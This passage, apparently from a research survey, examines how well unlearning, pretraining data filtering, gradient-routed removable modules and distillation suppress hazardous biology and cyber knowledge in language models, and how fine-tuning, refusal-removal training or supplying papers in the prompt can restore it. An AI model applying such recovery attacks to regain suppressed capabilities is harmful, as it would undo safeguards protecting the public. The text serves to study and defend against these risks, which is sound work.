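A detection rate measured on password-locked models may not apply to unlearned models, because the locks may be easier to undo. A locked model is trained to keep giving strong answers whenever the password appears, while unlearning gives the model no such practice. Greenblatt and colleagues also found signs that locks added by fine-tuning are shallow. On two of their four tasks, even a little training on the weak model's poor answers raised the score slightly. In a toy task with very small models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo as locks added later, though all the locks were eventually undone.

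Other results suggest that planted suppression can be harder to undo than unlearning. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the performance gap in Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, whereas Łucki and colleagues restored nearly all of an RMU model's score by fine-tuning on five abstracts. Someone who plants a capability can choose a lock that defeats the tests, while a developer who uses unlearning may mainly want to preserve the model's other capabilities.

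The type of suppression can affect whether a method recovers hidden knowledge, even when the knowledge is the same. Le and colleagues found that a change to models' internal activity reversed suppression caused by prompt instructions, but recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock. A tester should therefore not assume that a method calibrated on one type of suppression will work on the other.

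To answer the objection, researchers would have to hide known capabilities using unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger did this on a small scale with their deliberately hidden birthdays. A fuller study would test many unlearning methods, and skills as well as facts. It would also include models that had never learned the subject, without telling the testers which models were which. If tests detected the hidden capabilities as often as they do in password-locked models, the locks would be a reasonable substitute. Deeb and Roger's approach is also artificial because they froze the layers that hold the facts, while ordinary unlearning may change those weights.

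Using public unlearned models from which somebody has already recovered the knowledge would be easier, but it would favour the existing tests. Suppose 100 unlearned models retain a capability and the known methods can find it in 60. A new test that finds it in the same 60 would score 100 per cent on the confirmed cases, although its true detection rate is 60 per cent.

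## Filtering training data: comparing models trained with and without it

Recovery tests work best with a control model that never learned the subject, and data filtering produces one. A developer trains two models from scratch with the same design, settings and amount of text, but removes the dangerous documents from one model's training data. The unfiltered model gives the best available estimate of what the filtered model would have learned without the filter.

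A model trained on filtered data was never trained on the removed documents, so it cannot contain suppressed knowledge learned from them, whereas an unlearned model may. The filtered model is itself a retrained reference, with the removed documents as the forget set.

Let a(D, s) be a model's score after training on data D with random seed s, the number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its data. The average effect of the filter is

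E[a(filtered data, s)] − E[a(full data, s)],

where E is the mean over seeds. The experimenter decides which data each model gets, so the two means can differ only because of the data. But most developers can afford only one model of each kind, which gives a single draw from each distribution.

Other text also has to replace the removed documents, or the filtered twin would train on less data. Comparing the twins therefore measures the effect of replacing dangerous documents with other text.

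### What the filter takes out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained matched models of 6.9 billion weights with and without filtering, and tried to keep the filtered ones from learning the biology that WMDP tests. They had a language model extract technical terms from the 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the forget-set papers rather than in general biology papers. They treated any training document containing at least two of these terms as suspect.

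Keyword search takes little enough computation to run on the 410 million documents in the main training data. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. An optional second stage passes the flagged documents to a small text classifier. O'Brien and colleagues kept a flagged document only if it scored below 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

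The strong filter used the keywords alone. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final phase, which contained more science. The weak filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

Much of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. When the researchers used both stages and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, they removed only 0.94 per cent of the documents from the main phase, about a ninth of those the keywords had flagged. With the strong filter, they therefore measured the effect of removing a broad range of biology and medicine, and could not attribute it to removing the hazardous documents alone.

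### How much less the filtered models know

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. To find out which questions can be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers scored the remaining 868 separately. They also ran a version in which the options are never shown together, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would give 25 in every row.

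| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 53 | 40 | 41 |
| 405 that three models guessed from the options | 73 | 49 | 57 |
| The other 868 | 43 | 35 | 34 |
| 1,076 scored by the probability of each answer's text | 36 | 24 | 27 |

The strong filter removed 46 per cent of the unfiltered model's margin above chance across the full set of questions, and the whole margin in the last row. But the format in that row is so hard that even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, so the test could easily miss partial knowledge.

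The 868 questions may still contain clues. The best of the three guessing models got 54.67 per cent of all the questions right without seeing them, or about 696. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 right answers out of 868, or 34 per cent, which is almost exactly what the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. If a model with no knowledge would score 34 per cent, the strong filter removed about nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's margin over that score. The guessing models may be better than the filtered ones at spotting clues, so the share removed could be lower.

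A failed experiment also suggests that WMDP scores depend on more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information, then trained the filtered models on the result, hoping to confuse them further. This training often raised their scores instead. False information should not have taught the models correct biology, and the researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

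Filtering might also have removed practice material for multiple-choice tests. To check, the researchers trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. The unfiltered model gained 2.1 points on the 868 questions and the weakly filtered one gained 2.0. The gap between them hardly changed, so lack of practice does not explain it.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool, so that both twins trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which they describe as a relative reduction of 33 per cent:

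1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 46 per cent reduction. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points there but by only 2.9 points at Anthropic, where the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the two percentages are less comparable than they look. With the usual correction for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from 37 to 20 per cent in *Deep Ignorance* and from 12 to 8 per cent at Anthropic.

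When the unfiltered score is this close to chance, the relative reduction depends heavily on the baseline. If a model with no knowledge could score 28 per cent by using clues, the same two accuracies would give a reduction of 51 per cent. Chen and colleagues attach a margin of ±0.4 to each accuracy. If that is a standard error, the relative reduction could be anywhere from about 22 to 43 per cent, even with the baseline fixed at 25 per cent. They also chose the filter and its threshold after comparing several on these evaluations, which tends to make the chosen filter look slightly better than it is.

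Chen and colleagues' work also shows why a developer should not judge a filter by its accuracy on labelled documents. Their most accurate classifier on such documents was a large model following written instructions. When they added it after their usual classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than its twin trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were unlike real training data. They discovered the problem only by training models on the filtered data.

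### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

Further training can recover knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning. A model trained on filtered data has little or no such knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to train it on the subject, and the test measures how much training that takes.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the WMDP forget set twice, in 10,000 steps covering 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Circuit-breaking, the main alternative, in this study scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

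The attack took little computation in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. WMDP's forget set was ready to use, but someone who wanted truly dangerous instructions would need experts to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

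Adding active suppression to filtering may make the knowledge even harder to restore. *DETER* trained models on a filtered corpus and interrupted the training with steps of gradient ascent on medical text. It then counted the tokens of medical papers a model needed to predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion weights, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone. Counting tokens up to a fixed target is more informative than reporting that a model withstood a fixed attack, because it measures how much training is needed to restore the knowledge.

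An attacker can avoid that effort by putting the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well, because they could use facts from the abstract that they had not learned in training. Circuit-breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's handling of hazardous text wherever it came from. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

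How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers point out that someone who has the right paper could read it without a model. But a capable model could also explain the paper, combine it with others or apply it to a particular problem. Questions about a single abstract hardly test those abilities.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of smaller models that other researchers had trained with and without toxic text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and a prompt full of bad examples worked better on it than on the unfiltered one. They suggest that answering a question about virology takes precise information that only a few documents contain, while a model can pick up a hostile tone almost anywhere.

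### Why excluded viruses came back faster

Biological foundation models train on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this exclusion held up, using an evaluation called BioRiskEval.

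They fine-tuned the version with seven billion weights on all but one species of a virus genus, then measured its perplexity on the missing species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted that species about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. The result was the same for both genera they tested. When they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, recovery was much weaker. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20 per cent after 1,000 steps but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

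They also asked the model to rank mutations by their effect on a virus. The average rank correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded such viruses. This correlation is still weak, accounting for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Wei and colleagues do not claim that the fine-tuned model is a practical threat.

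The subject matter probably helps explain why O'Brien's models resisted attack for longer. Related viruses have similar genomes, so a model that trains on some species learns a good deal about the missing one. WMDP questions often depend on the result of a particular experiment, which a model can seldom infer from other experiments. The attackers' budgets were too similar to explain the difference. The 2,000 steps took 29 processor-hours, and O'Brien's attack took about 34 on slightly newer hardware, for models of nearly the same size.

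The two teams also measured different things. A model's perplexity can fall once it has learned the general statistics of a group of genomes, even if it can't do anything useful with them. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on influenza sequences, its perplexity dropped sharply within 100 steps, but predictions of how dangerous a strain was, based on the model's internal activity, hardly improved.

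They did find some of this information in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. A simple formula based on its internal activations gave a correlation of 0.159 on the mutation task. But the formula was fitted using 5,600 laboratory measurements, and the same procedure gave about 0.10 when applied to Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on DNA sequences. So roughly two-thirds of the correlation required no knowledge of genomes, though Evo 2 clearly added something.

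Without a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, nobody can tell how much the exclusion achieved. If that version had scored 0.17 on the mutation task, fine-tuning recovered almost everything the exclusion removed, whereas a score of 0.40 would mean that most of the exclusion's effect remained. ESM-2 is a poor substitute for the missing model because it differs from Evo 2 in design, size and the kind of sequence it trains on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap by training ESM-2 models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measuring how much computation is needed to restore what the filtered models lack.

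### One run of each model

The difference in scores between a model trained with the filter and one trained without it reflects chance as well as the filter's effect. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, chance alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of √2·σ. One run of each kind is not enough to estimate σ. Testing the two models on more questions reduces the error in measuring each model's score, but not the variation between training runs.

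Large models are rarely trained more than once because training them is expensive. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained each model once, but repeated the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights, using different data each time. The model's average over ten tests varied by only about 0.1 points, though its score on one of them ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with three billion weights from three seeds. The average again varied little, from 54.0 to 54.5, but the effect of the paper's intervention on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so researchers using only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

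If σ is 0.5 points on WMDP, the chance difference between twins has a standard deviation of 0.7. Anthropic's 2.9 points would be four times that, and O'Brien's 12.9 points would be far too large to be luck. If σ is 1.5, the standard deviation rises to 2.1. Anthropic's result would then be only 1.4 times the standard deviation and might well be luck, while O'Brien's would still be six times the standard deviation. Three runs are too few to tell which value is right, since an estimate of σ from three runs can easily be several times too small.

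Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the larger value is plausible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a 1,000-question test with a sampling error of ±3.4 points. When it repeated one recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice that sampling error.

O'Brien and colleagues' other models offer a partial check. The team combined the one-stage and two-stage filters in four ways across the two phases of training. On the 868 questions, the four filtered models scored between 34.0 and 36.8 per cent, against 43.0 for the unfiltered one. It is very unlikely that all four scored low by chance. But all four comparisons use the same unfiltered model, so if that model scored unusually high by chance, every comparison would exaggerate the effect of filtering.

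The same models differed much more on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The four filtered models scored between 47.3 and 54.1 per cent, and the unfiltered one scored 47.1. It is not obvious why removing virology papers would raise a score by seven points. In another part of the paper, what appears to be the same unfiltered model scores 51.9, so differences in how the test was run may account for much of the gap. A developer who had trained only one filtered and one unfiltered model might have concluded that filtering improves reading comprehension.

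Occasionally a training run fails. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a repeat run in which a model with 410 million weights failed to learn. If that had happened to the model trained on filtered data, its WMDP score would have suggested that filtering had completely suppressed the capability. Tests of general ability would have shown that the model had failed to learn other things too.

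### From small models to large ones

Repeating the experiment at one model size does not show what filtering does at another. The evidence so far suggests that the gap between filtered and unfiltered twins grows with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and trained models over a hundredfold range of computation. The effect of filtering grew across the whole range. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could have reached the filtered model's level in the unwanted subject with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

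A gap that grows with model size is encouraging, but it does not mean that the larger filtered model has less hazardous knowledge than the smaller one. Suppose two small models, trained without and with filtering, score 35 and 30 per cent on hazardous questions, and two large models score 80 and 55. The gap has grown from 5 points to 25, yet the large filtered model outscores both small ones. For someone worried about misuse, that model's score matters more than the size of the gap.

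Larger models may also gain the filtered knowledge in ways that small ones cannot, because they can infer more from the permitted text and make better use of documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 72 per cent. The filtering results may not carry over even to Llama 3.1. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold up as models become more capable, and that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

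### A release decision that asked a different question

In August 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, a language model whose training data it had filtered for hazardous biology. There was no version of the model trained without the filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether that would be worse than what was already available. It did not try to establish what the filter had removed.

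The researchers acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve expert problems, including the WMDP biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

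Their upper comparison was o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference, and every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3.

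The other comparison was with models whose weights anyone could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than any of these, but often only slightly. On the SecureBio tests, it scored on average about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capability already public, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

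Whether a model adds to the risk from models already public doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge was removed from it. A model that kept all of that knowledge would add nothing if an equally capable model were already public, and a heavily filtered model could still add to the risk if it reasoned better than other models and an attacker gave it the missing documents.

The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way. But it could instead understate the lead, because they may not have found the most effective attack on gpt-oss. They mention that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have made the model more dangerous.

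Wallace and colleagues did look briefly at one part of the filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for its o4-mini model. The two models performed similarly on general tests and, after both were trained in the same way not to refuse, on biology. They inferred that halving the data had no substantial effect. But the models differ in other ways, and one of those differences could have offset a loss. A fact that appeared in 20 documents will also usually remain in about ten after halving, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The result is therefore not evidence against filters that remove nearly every relevant document.

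A comparison with existing models has to be repeated for every release, because the existing models change. Marginal increases that each pass the comparison can also add up to a large one. If each new open model is three points more capable than the best before it, ten releases raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

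## Removable modules: switching a capability off inside one model

Removable modules depend on gradient routing, a training method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. After a network predicts a piece of text, training computes a gradient for every weight, a number giving the direction and strength of the change that would improve the prediction. Ordinarily every weight then changes, but in gradient routing the developer chooses which weights each piece of text can change. A post introducing the method, *gradient routing masking gradients to localize computation*, explains that developers do this by blocking some of the gradients. If text about viruses mainly changes one small group of neurons, most of what the model learns about viruses should end up there, and the developer can delete the group after training.

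### Dangerous text without a label

*Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, presents a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The researchers reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
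- On unlabelled text, training runs normally and any weight can change.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled text matters because no classifier finds every dangerous document. If a filter misses a document, the model learns as much from it as from any other. With SGTM, training on the labelled documents builds knowledge of the subject into the reserved weights, and unlabelled documents on the same subject then tend to change those weights too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

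To measure how much a model still learns from unlabelled text, the SGTM researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to delete its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The researchers call this percentage leakage. It stayed at or below 2 per cent even when 40 per cent of the Spanish had no label, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards. For a filter, leakage is 100 per cent by definition. Spanish is an easy case because nearly every word identifies the language, whereas a paper on a dangerous virus shares most of its words with harmless biology.

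The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 92 million tokens of biology, as it did for a model trained with their strict filter. It took 85 million for the weak filter's model and only 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may not mean much, because the SGTM model was slightly worse at everything. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model stopped early in training to match it on general text, the lead disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

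SGTM was less useful for a trusted laboratory that needs the biology. With the reserved weights still on, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. Text labelled as biology could not change the shared weights, and there were too few reserved weights to learn it all efficiently. Letting this text change some of the shared weights greatly improved the model with its reserved weights on, and deleting the reserved weights still removed much of the knowledge.

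### How GRAM trains its modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026, makes that compromise adjustable. If h is the input to a layer, the layer's output is

E_shared(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …,

where E_shared is the calculation that the layer's shared weights perform, Eᵢ is the calculation that module i performs, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

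Training on general text always updates the shared weights. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module was also active and updated on a fifth of these batches, which trained the model to work with modules on or off. On text about a dangerous subject, the model used both the shared weights and that subject's module to make predictions. Training on this text always updated the module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a stricter version, in which such text never updates the shared weights.

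Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code.

### What the compute ratio measures

They report results as a compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps. A GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 5,000, so its compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that it does as well as the fully trained ordinary model. In symbols,

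compute ratio = s(ℓ) / s(ℓ₀),

where ℓ is the tested model's loss on the subject, ℓ₀ is the ordinary model's final loss, and s gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. To find s, the researchers fit a smooth curve, loss = A(s + s₀)^−α, to about 100 measurements taken during the ordinary model's training.

A ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has half the knowledge. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a large difference in steps can produce only a small difference in prediction. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, halving the steps would raise the loss by only 7 per cent. The two models may also have reached the same loss in different ways. At step 5,000 the ordinary model had read about half the virology papers. A model that has read none of them may reach the same loss because it has finished learning general scientific English, yet know much less about viruses.

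### Before and after malicious fine-tuning

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other methods. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each configuration. For the second, they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each subject. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads the forget set.

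The table gives Roland and colleagues' compute ratios, averaged over three training runs and five configurations. One configuration had every subject removed, and the other four each kept one. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
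| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt seems to remove the most before fine-tuning, but much of what it removed comes back afterwards. The filtered models never learned the removed subjects, so their value of 0.58 after fine-tuning is roughly what the fine-tuning itself can teach. MaxEnt recovered 78 per cent of the gap between that value and the ordinary model's 1, or (0.906 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), and GRAM recovered 12 per cent. Both shares are probably a little too high, because the same fine-tuning might also have improved the ordinary model.

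GRAM therefore removes almost as much of the capability as filtering does. The small remainder is to be expected, because the shared weights learned from half of the dangerous batches. LoRA has no such remainder, because its frozen base model was never trained on text labelled as dangerous, so deleting every adapter restores the filtered model. On these results alone, a developer would have little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA, since each takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, compared with five for filtering.

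The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, an average of 0.49. Most of the cybersecurity result probably comes from permitted text. In the same configuration, the LoRA model had no access to the cybersecurity papers but scored 0.72, presumably because the general data included plenty of code and computer science.

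Compute ratios from different papers are not comparable. After SGTM, the Wikipedia model's biology was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained with about 1 per cent of the computation, a ratio of 0.01 compared with GRAM's 0.54. This does not show that SGTM was more thorough, because biology made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia text, about 15 times the share of each subject in GRAM's data, so an ordinary model gained more from it. The SGTM curve also came from finished models of different sizes, not from the progress of a single run.

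### Comparing a model with itself

Twins trained with and without filtering differ partly because of the filter and partly by chance. With GRAM, the developer can test the same weights with a module on and then off, so any difference in predictions can only come from the module. Roland and colleagues also turned up single modules gradually by setting mᵢ to values between 0 and 1. The model's compute ratio on the module's subject rose steadily to about 1, while its ratio on general text stayed the same. This is good evidence that the module holds what the model learned about that subject.

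The comparison also works for single words. Roland and colleagues took a sentence about latent herpes infection and compared each token's loss with the ordinary model's. With the virology module off, loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on ordinary words, and with the module on, the increase almost vanished. They picked their example sentences to illustrate the effect, so we can't infer from them how often it is this clear.

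Switching a module off measures what the module contributes, which may differ from what the rest of the model lacks. If a fact is stored in both the module and the shared weights, the model still has it after the module is switched off. Switching modules off can also damage other abilities, because the shared weights can come to depend on the modules. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues always ran a random module during training on general text. Switching all the modules off then cut the compute ratio on general text to 0.79. A large gap between performance with a module on and off could therefore be partly due to such damage, and the developer still needs the filtered model and the fine-tuning test to establish removal.

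Four modules give 16 configurations, and Roland and colleagues report scores for six: none on, each one alone, and all four. With all four on, a combination never used in training, the ratio on virology was 0.95, compared with 0.98 when only the virology module was on. With LoRA, turning on all the adapters lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.78. A developer can use the configurations to check whether removal works for each subject, but they are not independent experiments, because they share one set of weights and an unlucky training run would affect all of them.

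GRAM had a clearer advantage when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. They treated unlabelled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, but let every module learn from it for GRAM. With models of 400 million weights and every subject removed, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 while the others hardly changed, which removed about two-thirds of its advantage. In practice, the missing labels would not be random, because a classifier is likely to miss the same unusual kinds of document every time. The module might then have no similar labelled text to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future work.

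### Larger models and the widening gap

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data as the models grew. The compute ratios are for the removed subjects.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
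| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, though there was only one run of each model at 2 and 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues write in their blog post that virology was the removed subject, but according to the paper these models kept virology, and the ratios average the other three subjects. The trend is therefore not evidence about removing virology from large models.

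The improvement after fine-tuning is partly due to the test's design. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, which was about a fifth of the ordinary model's training text on a subject at the smallest size but only about 0.2 per cent at the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might have recovered much more.

Roland and colleagues state that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so here, as with filtered twins, the widening gap does not mean that larger models know less. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and the largest ordinary model used about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Forty-two per cent of the largest model's computation is therefore roughly 6,000 times as much as 70 per cent of the smallest model's.

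All these results measure how well the model predicts the next token, averaged over many tokens. In a laboratory protocol, a temperature that decides whether the procedure works has no more weight in that average than any other token. A model could therefore become useless for the protocol after a small average loss in accuracy, or still predict the crucial step after a large one. Nobody tested whether the GRAM models could help with a real task, or whether the separation remains after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic had not used the method in any Claude model and was unsure whether it ever would.

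Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any module to hold it separately. As with filtering, a model might also work out the missing subject from documents in its prompt. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post argues that removing the module would still help, because a company running the model could watch for such documents.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, to remove unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning rather than a subject learned in the original training.

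### Models that have already learned the subject

Routing works best if it starts before the model knows anything dangerous. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. With SGTM's masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on the WMDP biology questions after the researchers deleted those parts. The rule stops the original weights from learning more about the subject but doesn't remove what they have already learned. The researchers added two mechanisms to move that knowledge out of the original weights, and still needed a separate clean-up step after the deletion.

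Another option is to train a new network on the outputs of an unlearned model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model that knew a subject until its predictions nearly matched those of a model that had never learned it. When they then taught both models the subject, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one has the capability in its weights, which matters for every test of outputs.

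To leave the hidden capability behind, the researchers used distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each next token. They first suppressed a capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a student with random starting weights. The student is trained only on the teacher's behaviour, so it should not learn an ability that the teacher never shows. They tested three unlearning methods on two tasks, removing Korean from a model that could also use English, and removing multiplication and division from one that could also add and subtract. The students generally resisted relearning better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. But when RMU, one of the three methods, had suppressed the arithmetic poorly, the student relearned it quickly.

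Distillation takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning, but it adds little extra computation for a company that already distils its models to make them smaller. The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation, called UNDO, which partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. More scrambling made the capability harder to restore, but the repair took longer. On WMDP, UNDO made a model with two billion weights more resistant to relearning, but the researchers struggled to restore its general performance with the data and computing power they had.

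## Trials with people: measuring whether suppression reduces real help

Developers suppress dangerous capabilities so that fewer people will manage to do harm. Benchmark scores, recovery tests and compute ratios measure the model, so a developer who cites them as evidence of safety is assuming that harm falls with the score. Mahato (2026) avoids this assumption in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, which compares safeguards for biology assistants and states the strongest claim each result could support. The study measured refusals and test answers, so Mahato did not claim that biological risk had fallen.

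The worst events are too rare for us to measure the effect of suppression by counting them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. If suppression halved that risk, an observer would need more than 15,000 years of data with suppression, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

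Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says the end-to-end risk is "really hard" to test, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of the process. A randomised trial is a snapshot that includes people and estimates uplift, which is how much more they can do with a model than without it.

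### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

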